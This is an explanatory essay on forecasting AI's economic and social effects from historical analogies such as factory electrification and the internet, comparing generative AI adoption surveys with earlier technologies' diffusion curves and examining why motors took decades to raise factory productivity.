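# Forecasting AI's Effects on Society from Economic History, Organisational Change and Computer Security

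## What does it mean to forecast AI's effects from history?

Forecasting AI's effects from history means picking an earlier technology, working out what determined how it affected society, and inferring that AI will follow a similar course because the same factors apply to it. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists all reason this way, commonly from steam power, electricity, the computer or nuclear weapons. A typical inference is that offices will take decades to gain from AI because factories took decades to gain from electric motors.

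*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a paper on how people make sense of AI, draws roughly this inference. So do Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The motor, on their account, paid off only once owners had redesigned the factory around it. The inference has four parts:

- Source case, the past episode: the electrification of factories.
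- Target case, the present episode: the arrival of AI in offices.
- Shared cause: the technology pays off only after its users reorganise their work, and reorganising is slow.
- Predicted outcome: decades pass before large gains appear.

For forecasting purposes, a historical analogy is an inference that a new case will share an outcome with an earlier one because both share the cause of that outcome. Without a shared cause, the two events only look alike. Psychologists who study analogy similarly emphasise relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of an electric circuit, which is like a plumbing system although a wire looks nothing like a pipe. They call the last step of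 the reasoning a candidate inference. Someone reaches this claim about the new case by completing the structure the two cases share, and the claim still needs checking.

A forecaster can also use the past without any causal story, by taking a starting estimate from the outcomes of a set of past cases, called a reference class. For example, they might list steam, electricity, the computer and the internet, note how long each took to change the economy, and start from the middle of the range. But this list is so short that adding or dropping one case changes the estimate a good deal. People tend to mix the methods, taking a first number from the reference class and then adjusting it up or down based on an argument about causes.

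### What sort of technology AI is, and where it is in its spread

People usually put AI on that list because they consider it a general-purpose technology, a category economists already had. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) gave the category its standard definition. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) holds that AI meets all three conditions.

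Classifying a technology as general-purpose does not establish how long its effects will take to appear. The last condition requires it to lead to further inventions, which take time, but how much time is an open question for each new technology. Economists who compared information technology with electricity disagreed about how much the two had in common. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology fell short of electricity and would not bring comparable gains. Jovanovic and Rousseau judged the two eras similar and expected growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s.

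AI also differs from most of its predecessors because today's models are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that programmers using machine learning need to collect training examples instead of devising the logic for each new task. This difference may matter little to a forecast about office reorganisation but a lot to one based on lessons from ordinary software.

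How far a technology has spread also affects what one can infer. Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, which may require changes to firms, norms and laws. A review at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Adoption comes between the last two, when a single firm decides to use the tool, and that firm may go on billing, hiring and training juniors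 exactly as before. In slides on the same framework, Narayanan separates early adoption from adaptation, which is helpful because the delay in the factory story occurred during adaptation.

These stages involve two different forecasting targets. Invention concerns what trained systems will be able to do, and the later stages concern how people and institutions will respond. The history of factories is evidence about the response, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a model will be able to run a research project in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and claim that their argument for slow effects would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. A person could therefore be right that offices will change slowly but wrong that models will improve slowly, or the other way round. The two targets stay separate only as long as capable systems do not take over the work of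 reorganisation themselves.

### What makes a comparison sound

The standard a historical comparison must meet depends on its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, though it acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. A loose resemblance is enough to suggest something to investigate, but a forecast is a conclusion that people are meant to believe, so a comparison used to support one must meet a higher standard.

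For the factory inference, that means first checking that slow reorganisation caused the delay in the source case. This is hard because nobody can rerun electrification with well-designed factories from the start. If the delay came mostly from owners waiting for their paid-off steam engines to wear out, the inference to offices would be weaker, since a firm doesn't have to replace old machinery to subscribe to a chatbot. Finding the same cause in several episodes would strengthen the inference. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) offers some support, describing how steam power meant moving workers into factories, electrification meant revamping production lines, and information technology meant reshaping firms' administration. These three cases are better evidence than one, but they are still a small sample.

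The cause must also be present in the target case, and differences between the cases matter only if they affect that cause. For example, AI is software and a motor is a physical object, which matters a great deal for weapons inspection but is fairly unimportant for a claim about how long managers take to redesign jobs.

Proposals to govern AI through its hardware are a harder case for the same check. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, several of which compare advanced computer chips with fissile material. The supposed shared cause is a scarce physical input that authorities can track. Advanced chips do come from a concentrated supply chain, which supports the comparison. But chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect. A developer who releases a trained model's weights (the numbers that training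 produces) also gives others a finished capability, which has no direct parallel in the nuclear case. Both differences bear on the supposed shared cause. The inference from nuclear history still holds for the making of new models, but it is much weaker for the spread of existing ones.

Hatz is more generous about analogies in general, concluding that many of their uses do not need close similarity. People can draw on nuclear history for concepts such as deterrence, for examples of schemes that failed, and to open bold proposals to discussion. That seems right for policy design, where learning that an inspection agency would not work for AI is itself useful. Such analogies help forecasters less, because a long list of differences between the two cases may rule out one prediction without suggesting another.

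### Separating what a technology forces from what people choose

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, object to what they call gestalt analogies, which convey the size of a change without identifying the property being compared. "AI is the new printing press" could be a claim about the scale of copying, the loss of old authorities, or the speed of cultural change, and each reading implies a different lesson. They propose asking where a technology acts, by what logic it organises what it acts on, and through what technical mechanism.

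The same technology can have quite different effects in different settings. In news reporting, the telegraph shortened the time between an event and the report of it. In commodity markets, it reorganised trade and gave rise to modern financial speculation. A forecaster who compares AI to the telegraph therefore has to specify the setting to identify the source case.

Qadri and colleagues illustrate the difference between logic and mechanism with tools for finding information. A book index, a library card catalogue and Google's original ranking method, PageRank, have very different mechanisms but share the logic of pointing to a separate source that the reader can consult. A language model is also used to find information, but its logic is to infer a probable answer from patterns across its training data. Its mechanism is to break text into fragments and predict the next one. The forecast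 that "AI will do for search what the catalogue did for libraries" fails because the user no longer receives a pointer to a source.

They then divide consequences into structural ones, which follow from the mechanism itself, and contingent ones, which depend on choices that remain open. In their example, the printing press had the structural consequence of producing thousands of identical texts, which ended the errors scribes introduced when copying by hand. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent because it depended on movements to translate scripture into everyday languages and on local princes willing to protect the reformers. A forecaster in 1460 who understood the press perfectly could have predicted the identical copies but not the Reformation, because the press did not determine what the princes would decide.

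The same division complicates the factory inference. The motor's mechanism made it possible to power each machine without a central shaft. The decades of delay depended on owners, architects and workers, so they fall on the contingent side. The forecast could still be right, because people may be slow in similar ways in every century. But it is a forecast about the pace of institutions, and no amount of knowledge about motors or models will confirm it. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor take a compatible position, that social effects emerge from the interaction of technology and people and tend not to be predictable from the technology alone. They point out that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not, in their judgement, materialised.

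Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between structural and contingent consequences can move. They class the loss of traceable sources as structural for language models, and hold that it partly persists even when a system looks up documents before answering, because the user still reads a rewritten version. Yet one of their remedies is a system restricted to generating text from the passages it has retrieved. If such a system can be built, the loss is structural only for a particular mechanism, which designers can choose to change. AI developers revise their mechanisms constantly, whereas the printing press kept its basic mechanism for a very long time, so a structural forecast about AI will probably hold for less time than one about print.

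### How the choice of source case changes the forecast

Suppose three forecasters each reason carefully about causes but start from different historical episodes. The one who starts from electricity looks at how firms reorganised and predicts large gains after a long wait. On this view, the most important variable is how quickly firms learn to work differently.

A forecaster who compares AI to nuclear weapons focuses on rare disasters and rivalry between states, hardly thinks about productivity, and allows that ordinary life may go on much as before, as it did after 1945. In Makrehchi's (2025) *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the comparison implies that AI could cause irreversible harm, that it has both civilian and hostile uses, and that there is a case for independent audits and export controls. The comparison is poor in places. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review reject "arms race"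 as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than one kind of weapon.

A forecast that starts from the Industrial Revolution focuses on workers and owners. Makrehchi infers that long-run growth is likely and short-run shocks are inevitable, that machines will take over tasks more often than whole jobs, and that cheap mass-produced work will displace the middle of the market while bespoke work at the top keeps its price. Even the timing of the Industrial Revolution is not fully settled. According to the IMF article, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains came only after 1830 and were smaller than earlier historians thought, because steam-powered sectors at first made up a small part of the economy.

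Makrehchi treats these comparisons as complementary, which is partly right, since a prediction about catastrophe and a prediction about wages can both come true. But when two comparisons are used to predict the same quantity, such as how fast AI will change the economy, the forecaster has to choose between them.

A forecaster who chooses a technology as a precedent must also choose which period of its history to study. Studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945 deal with secrecy among scientists. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz covers, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope of keeping a secret lead. Studies of the years just after the war deal with the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because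 it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The later Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons was a relative success that, on one reading, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The nuclear precedent can therefore support pessimism or qualified optimism about international agreement, depending on the decade.

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, reject the industrial comparison altogether. They argue that AI amplifies thought, whereas steam amplified muscle, so AI is better compared to writing and the printing press. They expect a faster and more pervasive revolution than the industrial one. AI does resemble writing, but the resemblance doesn't imply speed, since writing took centuries to spread by Makrehchi's account. Their claim about speed rests instead on the internet, which can put a new model before millions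 of people within weeks, and on the 100 million users ChatGPT gained in its first two months. Those facts concern distribution and adoption, and would hold even if AI resembled steam.

### Beliefs about technological change

Some careful people compare AI to electricity, while others think it has no precedent. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over AI's future rest largely on beliefs about how technology and history work, and much less on technical facts about AI. They study the debate over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. "Transformationalists" expect it to arrive soon and remake society, while "sceptics" doubt one or both of these claims. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable, and weak ones regard it as probable.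 Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can make meaningful long-range predictions of this kind.

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a side has to answer three questions, knowingly or not. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it? Over what span of time is it reasonable to predict technology? And does technological progress speed up, hold steady or slow down? They frame the last question in terms of how fast bottlenecks grow compared with the innovations that overcome them. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth continues roughly as before. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next one easier and progress accelerates.

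A long quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis shows how much can hang on the third question. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, with fast growth and then a plateau, but he holds that successive technologies stack their S-curves into an overall exponential. Modis thinks that Kurzweil is looking at the middle of one big S-curve. Early data can hardly decide between an exponential and an S-curve. Take the standard S-curve, the logistic, with ceiling L:

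f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where k is the growth rate and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − m)). When the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling the two differ by about 1%, and at 10% of the ceiling by about 11%. Only at the halfway mark is the exponential twice as high. With noisy historical data, a forecaster who is still on the early part of the curve has to bring the answer along.

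Extrapolating exponential growth and fitting S-curves have both produced bad forecasts. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction, and he went on to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

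These failures also count a little against Fisher and Severini's view that answers to their three questions are not open to scientific proof. Proof may be too much to ask for, but evidence does bear on the question of pace. Modis made a numerical claim that was wrong. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is evidence for bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini's close reading of prominent writers shows that beliefs about the three questions figure in the arguments, but not how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on the technical facts. Still, they identify a hazard for historical forecasting. Someone who already expects plateaus will find electricity a natural source case, and may then cite electricity as the reason for expecting a plateau.

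### Whether AI will follow precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their huge effects, and expect AI's economic and social effects to unfold over decades because organisations and institutions adapt slowly, however fast the models improve. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

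The opposing view is that earlier tools are a poor precedent for AI because AI systems can plan and act on their own. Such systems might improve their successors and take over some of the work that held earlier technologies back. Makrehchi describes a version of this view, which he does not fully accept, in which capabilities spread too quickly for standards, regulation or treaties to constrain them.

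Makrehchi proposes observations that could distinguish a break with the past from continuity. Evidence that AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight would point to a break. So would evidence that AI overwhelms labour markets, schools and courts within months, whereas adaptation within years would point to continuity. This last test is too coarse to settle the inference about factories and offices, because if offices reorganised around AI in five years, Makrehchi would count that as continuity even though the forecast of decades would be wrong.

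## How fast did earlier technologies spread, and how does AI compare?

Whether offices take five years or thirty to reorganise around AI depends partly on how fast people adopt it. By one count of American workers, generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or audio on request) has spread about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the personal computer. By another count, it is roughly where the electric motor was at the same age. The results differ because the counts measure different things and start in different years.

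### The S-curve

The share of people who use a new technology usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The logistic curve that Kurzweil and Modis argued over, with its ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint m, describes this path. If f is the share of people using the technology at time t, the curve's slope is:

df/dt = k · f · (1 − f/L)

Growth depends on the share of people who already use the technology (f) and the fraction of eventual users who have yet to start (1 − f/L). Suppose everyone eventually adopts it (L = 100%) and the growth constant k is 0.5 a year. Adoption then rises by about one percentage point a year when 2% of people use the technology, 12.5 points a year at 50%, and about one point a year at 98%.

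In the early phase, the product is usually expensive or awkward, few people know anyone who has it, and those with the most to gain buy it. In the middle phase, prices fall, the product improves, and newcomers can learn from colleagues who already use it. Growth slows in the late phase because the remaining people have little use for the technology, can't afford it, or work under rules that forbid it.

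Economists have two main explanations for this pattern. One treats adoption as a contagion, in which people take up a technology after meeting someone who uses it. In the other, which doesn't require contact between people, each person adopts once the price falls to what the technology is worth to them. These thresholds cluster near the middle of the range, and the price falls steadily. Both explanations produce an S-curve, but a forecaster would track different things under each. If thresholds matter most, a better or cheaper product can raise the ceiling, L, so treating L as fixed is risky for a technology that improves as quickly as AI.

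In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* describes the logistic shape as characteristic of traditional measures, which count adopters. But in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the data include how much people use them. This makes sense because a household can get its first electrical connection only once, but it can keep buying appliances for decades.

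### How long technologies took to reach each country

The best-known estimate of how fast technologies spread comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). The paper fitted a model to data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely between technologies and countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies. A later extension, *How do new technologies diffuse*, added recent information technologies and sustainable energy sources. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

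The lag of about 40 years in these studies is a poor guide to how long AI will take to change offices. The lag is measured only up to when a country begins to use a technology, which may be long before most of its people do. It also averages over rich and poor countries, and over steam-age inventions that had to travel by ship. Anyone with a browser could open ChatGPT soon after its launch in most of the world, so for generative AI this lag is close to zero in many countries.

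How much people use a technology is separate from how soon it arrives, and it has become more important in explaining income differences between countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) attributes a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence in incomes to differences in how long countries took to adopt technologies, and the twentieth-century divergence to differences in how intensively they used them. An extension of this work to 31 technologies found that developing economies used them about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

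Similar gaps have already appeared in AI use among rich countries that got the technology at about the same time. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large differences in use between the United States and Europe and within Europe. Differences in the mix of workers and firms account for an important share of these gaps. Use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

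### Four technologies on one clock

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a November 2026 paper mainly about jobs, Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang compare electricity, the personal computer, the internet and generative AI by measuring time from what they consider each technology's first usable product. For electricity this is the power line from Niagara to Buffalo in 1896, for computers the Apple II and its two rivals of 1977, and for the internet its opening to commercial traffic in 1995. For generative AI they choose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

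Both authors are affiliated with the AI company micro1, and Esposito also has a post at Northeastern University. They therefore have a commercial interest in the subject, but their adoption figures come from public surveys that others can check.

The table gives their main figures for use at work. The last column instead counts from the release of the IBM PC in 1981 and of ChatGPT in November 2022. Both columns count the internet from 1995.

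| What was counted (United States) | Share | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory power from electric motors, 1904 | 10% | 8 | – |
| Workers using a computer, 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Workers using a computer, 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Workers using the internet, 1997 | 16% | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Workers using the internet, 2001 | 42% | 6 | 6 |
| Workers using generative AI, mid-2024 | 33% | 5½ | under 2 |
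| Workers using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 | 45% | 7 | 3½ |

Counting from GPT-2, AI adoption is well ahead of the computer's at the same age and about level with the internet's. Esposito and Zhang describe this as fast "but not without precedent". However, the internet figures jump from 26% of workers in 2000 to 42% in 2001 and are still at 42% in 2003, probably partly because of how the surveys asked the question. If so, internet use grew more smoothly than the figures suggest, and it is uncertain how closely AI matches it at any one age.

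The AI figures come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes them in its data service, FRED. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) confirms both numbers, giving 33.3% for the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2% for the second quarter of 2026. The survey asks employed adults aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" This copies the Census Bureau's question about computers, so the table's figures for computers and AI, at least, are based on nearly the same question.

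Those answers are less certain than they look. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) originally put work use at 26.5% across their August and November 2024 surveys. FRED now gives 33.3% and 31.0% for the same two quarters. The original figure for AI after two years was close to the 25% for computers after three, and the economists concluded that the two had spread equally fast at work. The higher figures would put AI ahead. Surveys also disagree about whether work use is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that Gallup and the Bick team find it rising towards 50%, while Hartley and colleagues find it falling.

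Outside work, AI has spread faster still. Counting from GPT-2, between 39% and 45% of adults used generative AI in years five and six. Household internet access reached that level in year five, while computer ownership took 22 years and electric service took 26. These comparisons mix individuals with households, though. Everyone in a house with electricity in 1922 had access to it, whereas one adult's use of a chatbot doesn't mean the rest of the family uses it.

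### Starting the clock at ChatGPT

Counting from ChatGPT's release makes AI look much faster than the internet. AI reached 45% of workers after three and a half years, while the internet had reached only 26% after five. The comparison with computers hardly changes if they are also counted from a later start, the IBM PC rather than the machines of 1977, because both starting dates then move by about four years. AI's share of workers is still nearly twice the computer's at the same age. The claim that AI has spread faster than the computer at work is therefore fairly robust, but whether it has outpaced the internet depends on the starting date.

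Anthropic (2025), which develops and sells the Claude models, calls the speed of AI adoption "unprecedented". According to its Economic Index report, AI reached adoption rates in two years that the internet took around five years to reach. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but the arithmetic is sound if the count starts at ChatGPT. The claim depends on that start date, because AI took about as long as the internet did when counted from GPT-2.

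Both dates are open to reasonable objections. The year 2019 seems too early because hardly any office worker could have used GPT-2, a research model, whereas an office worker could buy an Apple II in 1977 and use it. Historians remember the IBM PC and ChatGPT because they were hits, so counting from their releases leaves out the slow first phase of the S-curve. Bick and colleagues, who start at ChatGPT, acknowledge that starting the computer count in 1977 would make early adoption look slower. They also disclose that they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

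One way to avoid disputes over dates is to compare technologies at the same level of use instead of the same age. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) does this for 16 European countries, using surveys that have covered the internet since 2002 and generative AI since 2025. In the United States, the original estimates of AI use in 2024 and computer use in 1984 were also nearly equal. Bick and colleagues found that workers with degrees were about twice as likely as others to use either technology. Men were more likely than women to use AI, but women had been more likely to use computers because so many secretaries used them. Matching by level shows who adopts a technology early, but it can't show how fast the technology spreads.

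### Adoption by firms

Firms report much less AI use than workers do. The main official source in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which polls businesses with employees every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share immediately rose to 17%. By October 2026 it was 24%.

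Other readings of the Census data are similar. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, compared with about 41% of workers in the Bick team's survey that November. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plotted the Census survey results through the October 22, 2026 release and marked the two halves of the series as not comparable.

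A forecaster who ignores the change in the question's wording will overestimate the speed of adoption. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the figures from before the change imply a growth rate k of about 0.5 a year, and so do those from after it. Calculating k from the first and last figures gives about 0.7, but the difference comes entirely from the new wording. Firms seem to have adopted AI at a steady pace throughout.

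The survey has also misled people in the other direction. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the survey's data that appeared to show AI use declining at large companies. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, use at firms with 250 or more employees had risen to 40.7%, the highest of any size group.

That figure also helps explain why the share for all firms is so low. The survey counts a shop with three employees and a bank with 50,000 as one business each, and most businesses are small. Many employees also use AI that their employer never bought. Aaron Levie, who runs the storage company Box, said in an interview that workers brought his product into their firms the same way in the early 2010s, by signing up on the web without involving the IT department. We therefore can't infer the share of workers using AI from the share of firms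 using it. Esposito and Zhang compare the 24% of businesses using AI in 2026 with the 25% of workers using computers in 1984, but the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence, since one is a share of firms and the other a share of workers.

### Users, hours and changed production

The most widely quoted evidence that AI is spreading quickly is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. By December 2024, OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users worldwide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the usual objection, that adoption should be measured by deep integration into the economy rather than by sign-ups.

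The objection has merit because AI costs so little to start using. A computer in 1984 was expensive, and the early internet required a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT is free to try, and when it launched, about 97% of working-age Americans already lived in a household with internet access, through networks that had taken decades to build. Bick and colleagues point out that equal adoption therefore doesn't imply equal benefit, since people will try a free tool for a small gain but won't buy an expensive machine for the same gain. Still, the low cost is an advantage that may let AI keep spreading faster.

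Forecasters who count users will place AI near the middle of its adoption curve, but measuring hours of use will put it near the start. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, which is proportionally slightly faster growth.

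Hours are also a better match for the electricity data. The 1904 figure for motors is a share of factory power, so it measures how much work the technology did. A factory with a single motor would have added almost nothing to it, whereas a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month counts fully towards the 45%. AI reached 6.3% of work hours after seven years and electric motors reached 10% of factory power after eight, so AI no longer looks faster than electricity. The comparison is rough, because the AI figure covers the whole economy and the motor figure only manufacturing, and because counting from ChatGPT's release would halve AI's age. But it still removes most of the apparent gap between AI and electricity, the slowest technology in the table.

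For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked workers which of their ten most important tasks they used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five narrowly defined occupations, but the share exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task. People doing almost identical work often differ in whether they use it.

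This pattern could mean that AI is of limited use or that it is still early. The economists favour the second explanation, that people learn gradually. Experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and workers whose jobs include a task that suits AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. It seems to take a one-time effort to learn the tool for one clear purpose, and little more to extend it to others. If that is correct, people will keep finding more uses for AI even after the number of new users levels off, and counts of users will not measure that growth.

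Surveys of managers give some indication of whether businesses have changed how they produce things, which counts of users and hours of use do not. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

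Goldman Sachs found a similar gap in August 2026 among 2,473 small businesses that had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The 86% is probably too high for small businesses in general, because owners who join a bank's training programme are not typical. The gap is more informative, since even these keen adopters had mostly added AI to their existing businesses.

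### Fitting a curve to the survey

It is tempting to fit an S-curve to the survey of workers and read off when adoption will be complete. Doing so requires a ceiling, and the data so far can't supply one. Rearranging the logistic formula gives a straight line:

ln(f / (L − f)) = k(t − m)

Once the forecaster has chosen L, two observations are enough to calculate k and m. The survey gives 33.3% in August 2024 and 45.2% in May 2026, 1.75 years later. With a ceiling of 60%, the left-hand side rises from 0.22 to 1.12, so k is 0.90 / 1.75, or about 0.51 a year. With a ceiling of 100%, it rises from −0.70 to −0.19, so k is about 0.29 a year.

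| Ceiling | Growth rate k | Midpoint | Reaches 90% of its ceiling | Use in May 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 a year | early 2024 | mid-2028 | 54% |
| 100% | 0.29 a year | early 2027 | late 2034 | 59% |

Both ceilings are defensible. Computer use at work was only 56% in 2003, 26 years after the first mass-market machines, because many jobs still didn't involve a computer. A forecaster who expects AI to stay out of the same sort of jobs would set the ceiling at around 60%. The case for a higher ceiling is that AI comes built into software people already have, and its use has passed 70% in some occupations. Modis's forecast for the internet failed because he set the ceiling too low.

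Both curves pass exactly through the two observations and are never much more than half a point apart between those dates. The survey itself varies by more than that. It fell by more than two points between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, and starting the fit from that lower figure brings the later end date forward from 2034 to 2032. The figures for the quarters between the two observations are slight evidence for the higher ceiling. With a ceiling of 60%, growth should have been slowing since before the first observation, but adoption rose by about four points in the first year and nearly eight in the following nine months. The latest quarterly gains have been shrinking again, from 3.4 points to 2.7 and then 1.8, which could be the start of a plateau or just noise.

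By May 2028 the curves will be five to six percentage points apart, enough for a survey of this size to distinguish them. If the ceiling is 60%, adoption will have almost reached it by then.

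## Why did factories gain so slowly from electricity, and does AI demand similar reorganisation?

Even if most office workers use AI by 2028, their offices may not produce much more. By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half the power for American factory machinery, but the big gains in manufacturing productivity came in the following decade. People who forecast a slow payoff from AI usually say the delay occurred because owners had to rearrange their factories before motors made much difference to output.

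### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which stood in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. One broken shaft could stop a whole room of machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the writings of engineers and factory managers to trace how electricity replaced this system.

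Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Early adopters put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver without having to change how people worked on the floor.

During the 1890s some owners adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that powered a group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over about 40 shops. Owners could now stop one group of machines while the rest kept running, and could put departments in separate wings that would have been hard to reach with a shaft from a central engine. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%, but this saved little money because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost.

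The last step was unit drive, with a motor on every machine. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. Each motor had to be big enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive. But owners could now put machines anywhere, so they arranged them in the order of the work, which reduced carrying. With no shafts overhead, they could also install cranes and better lighting. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 an engineering professor who had collected manufacturers' reports said that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts speaking at technical meetings, so they probably overstate the gains.

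| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity for driving machinery | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | Line shafts, with some group drive |
| 1909 | about 25% | Group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive in most new installations |

Nobody collected statistics on the arrangements, so the last column is less certain than the shares. Devine inferred it from engineers' debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities.

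### Why owners waited

The economist Paul David made this history famous among people who study computers with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which he tried to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In a passage that the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reprints, he pointed out that as much time had passed between Edison's first power stations and 1900 as between Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor and 1990. In 1900, factories were still more than a decade from getting half their power from electric motors, so impatience with computers in 1990 was premature.

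David blamed the delay mainly on old factories built around steam engines. They still worked, and scrapping them to save on fuel and handling would have lost money. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that before the 1920s owners often just added motors to existing equipment, which limited what the motors could do. When investment picked up in the 1920s, firms built new plants around unit drive (a separate motor for each machine), often on a single storey with the machines in sequence. Some owners never converted, and Devine found a shoe factory in Maine that still ran on line shafts in 1962.

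Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 manufacturers generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and large regional utilities did not bring prices down substantially until after about 1914. Toolmakers had also designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive.

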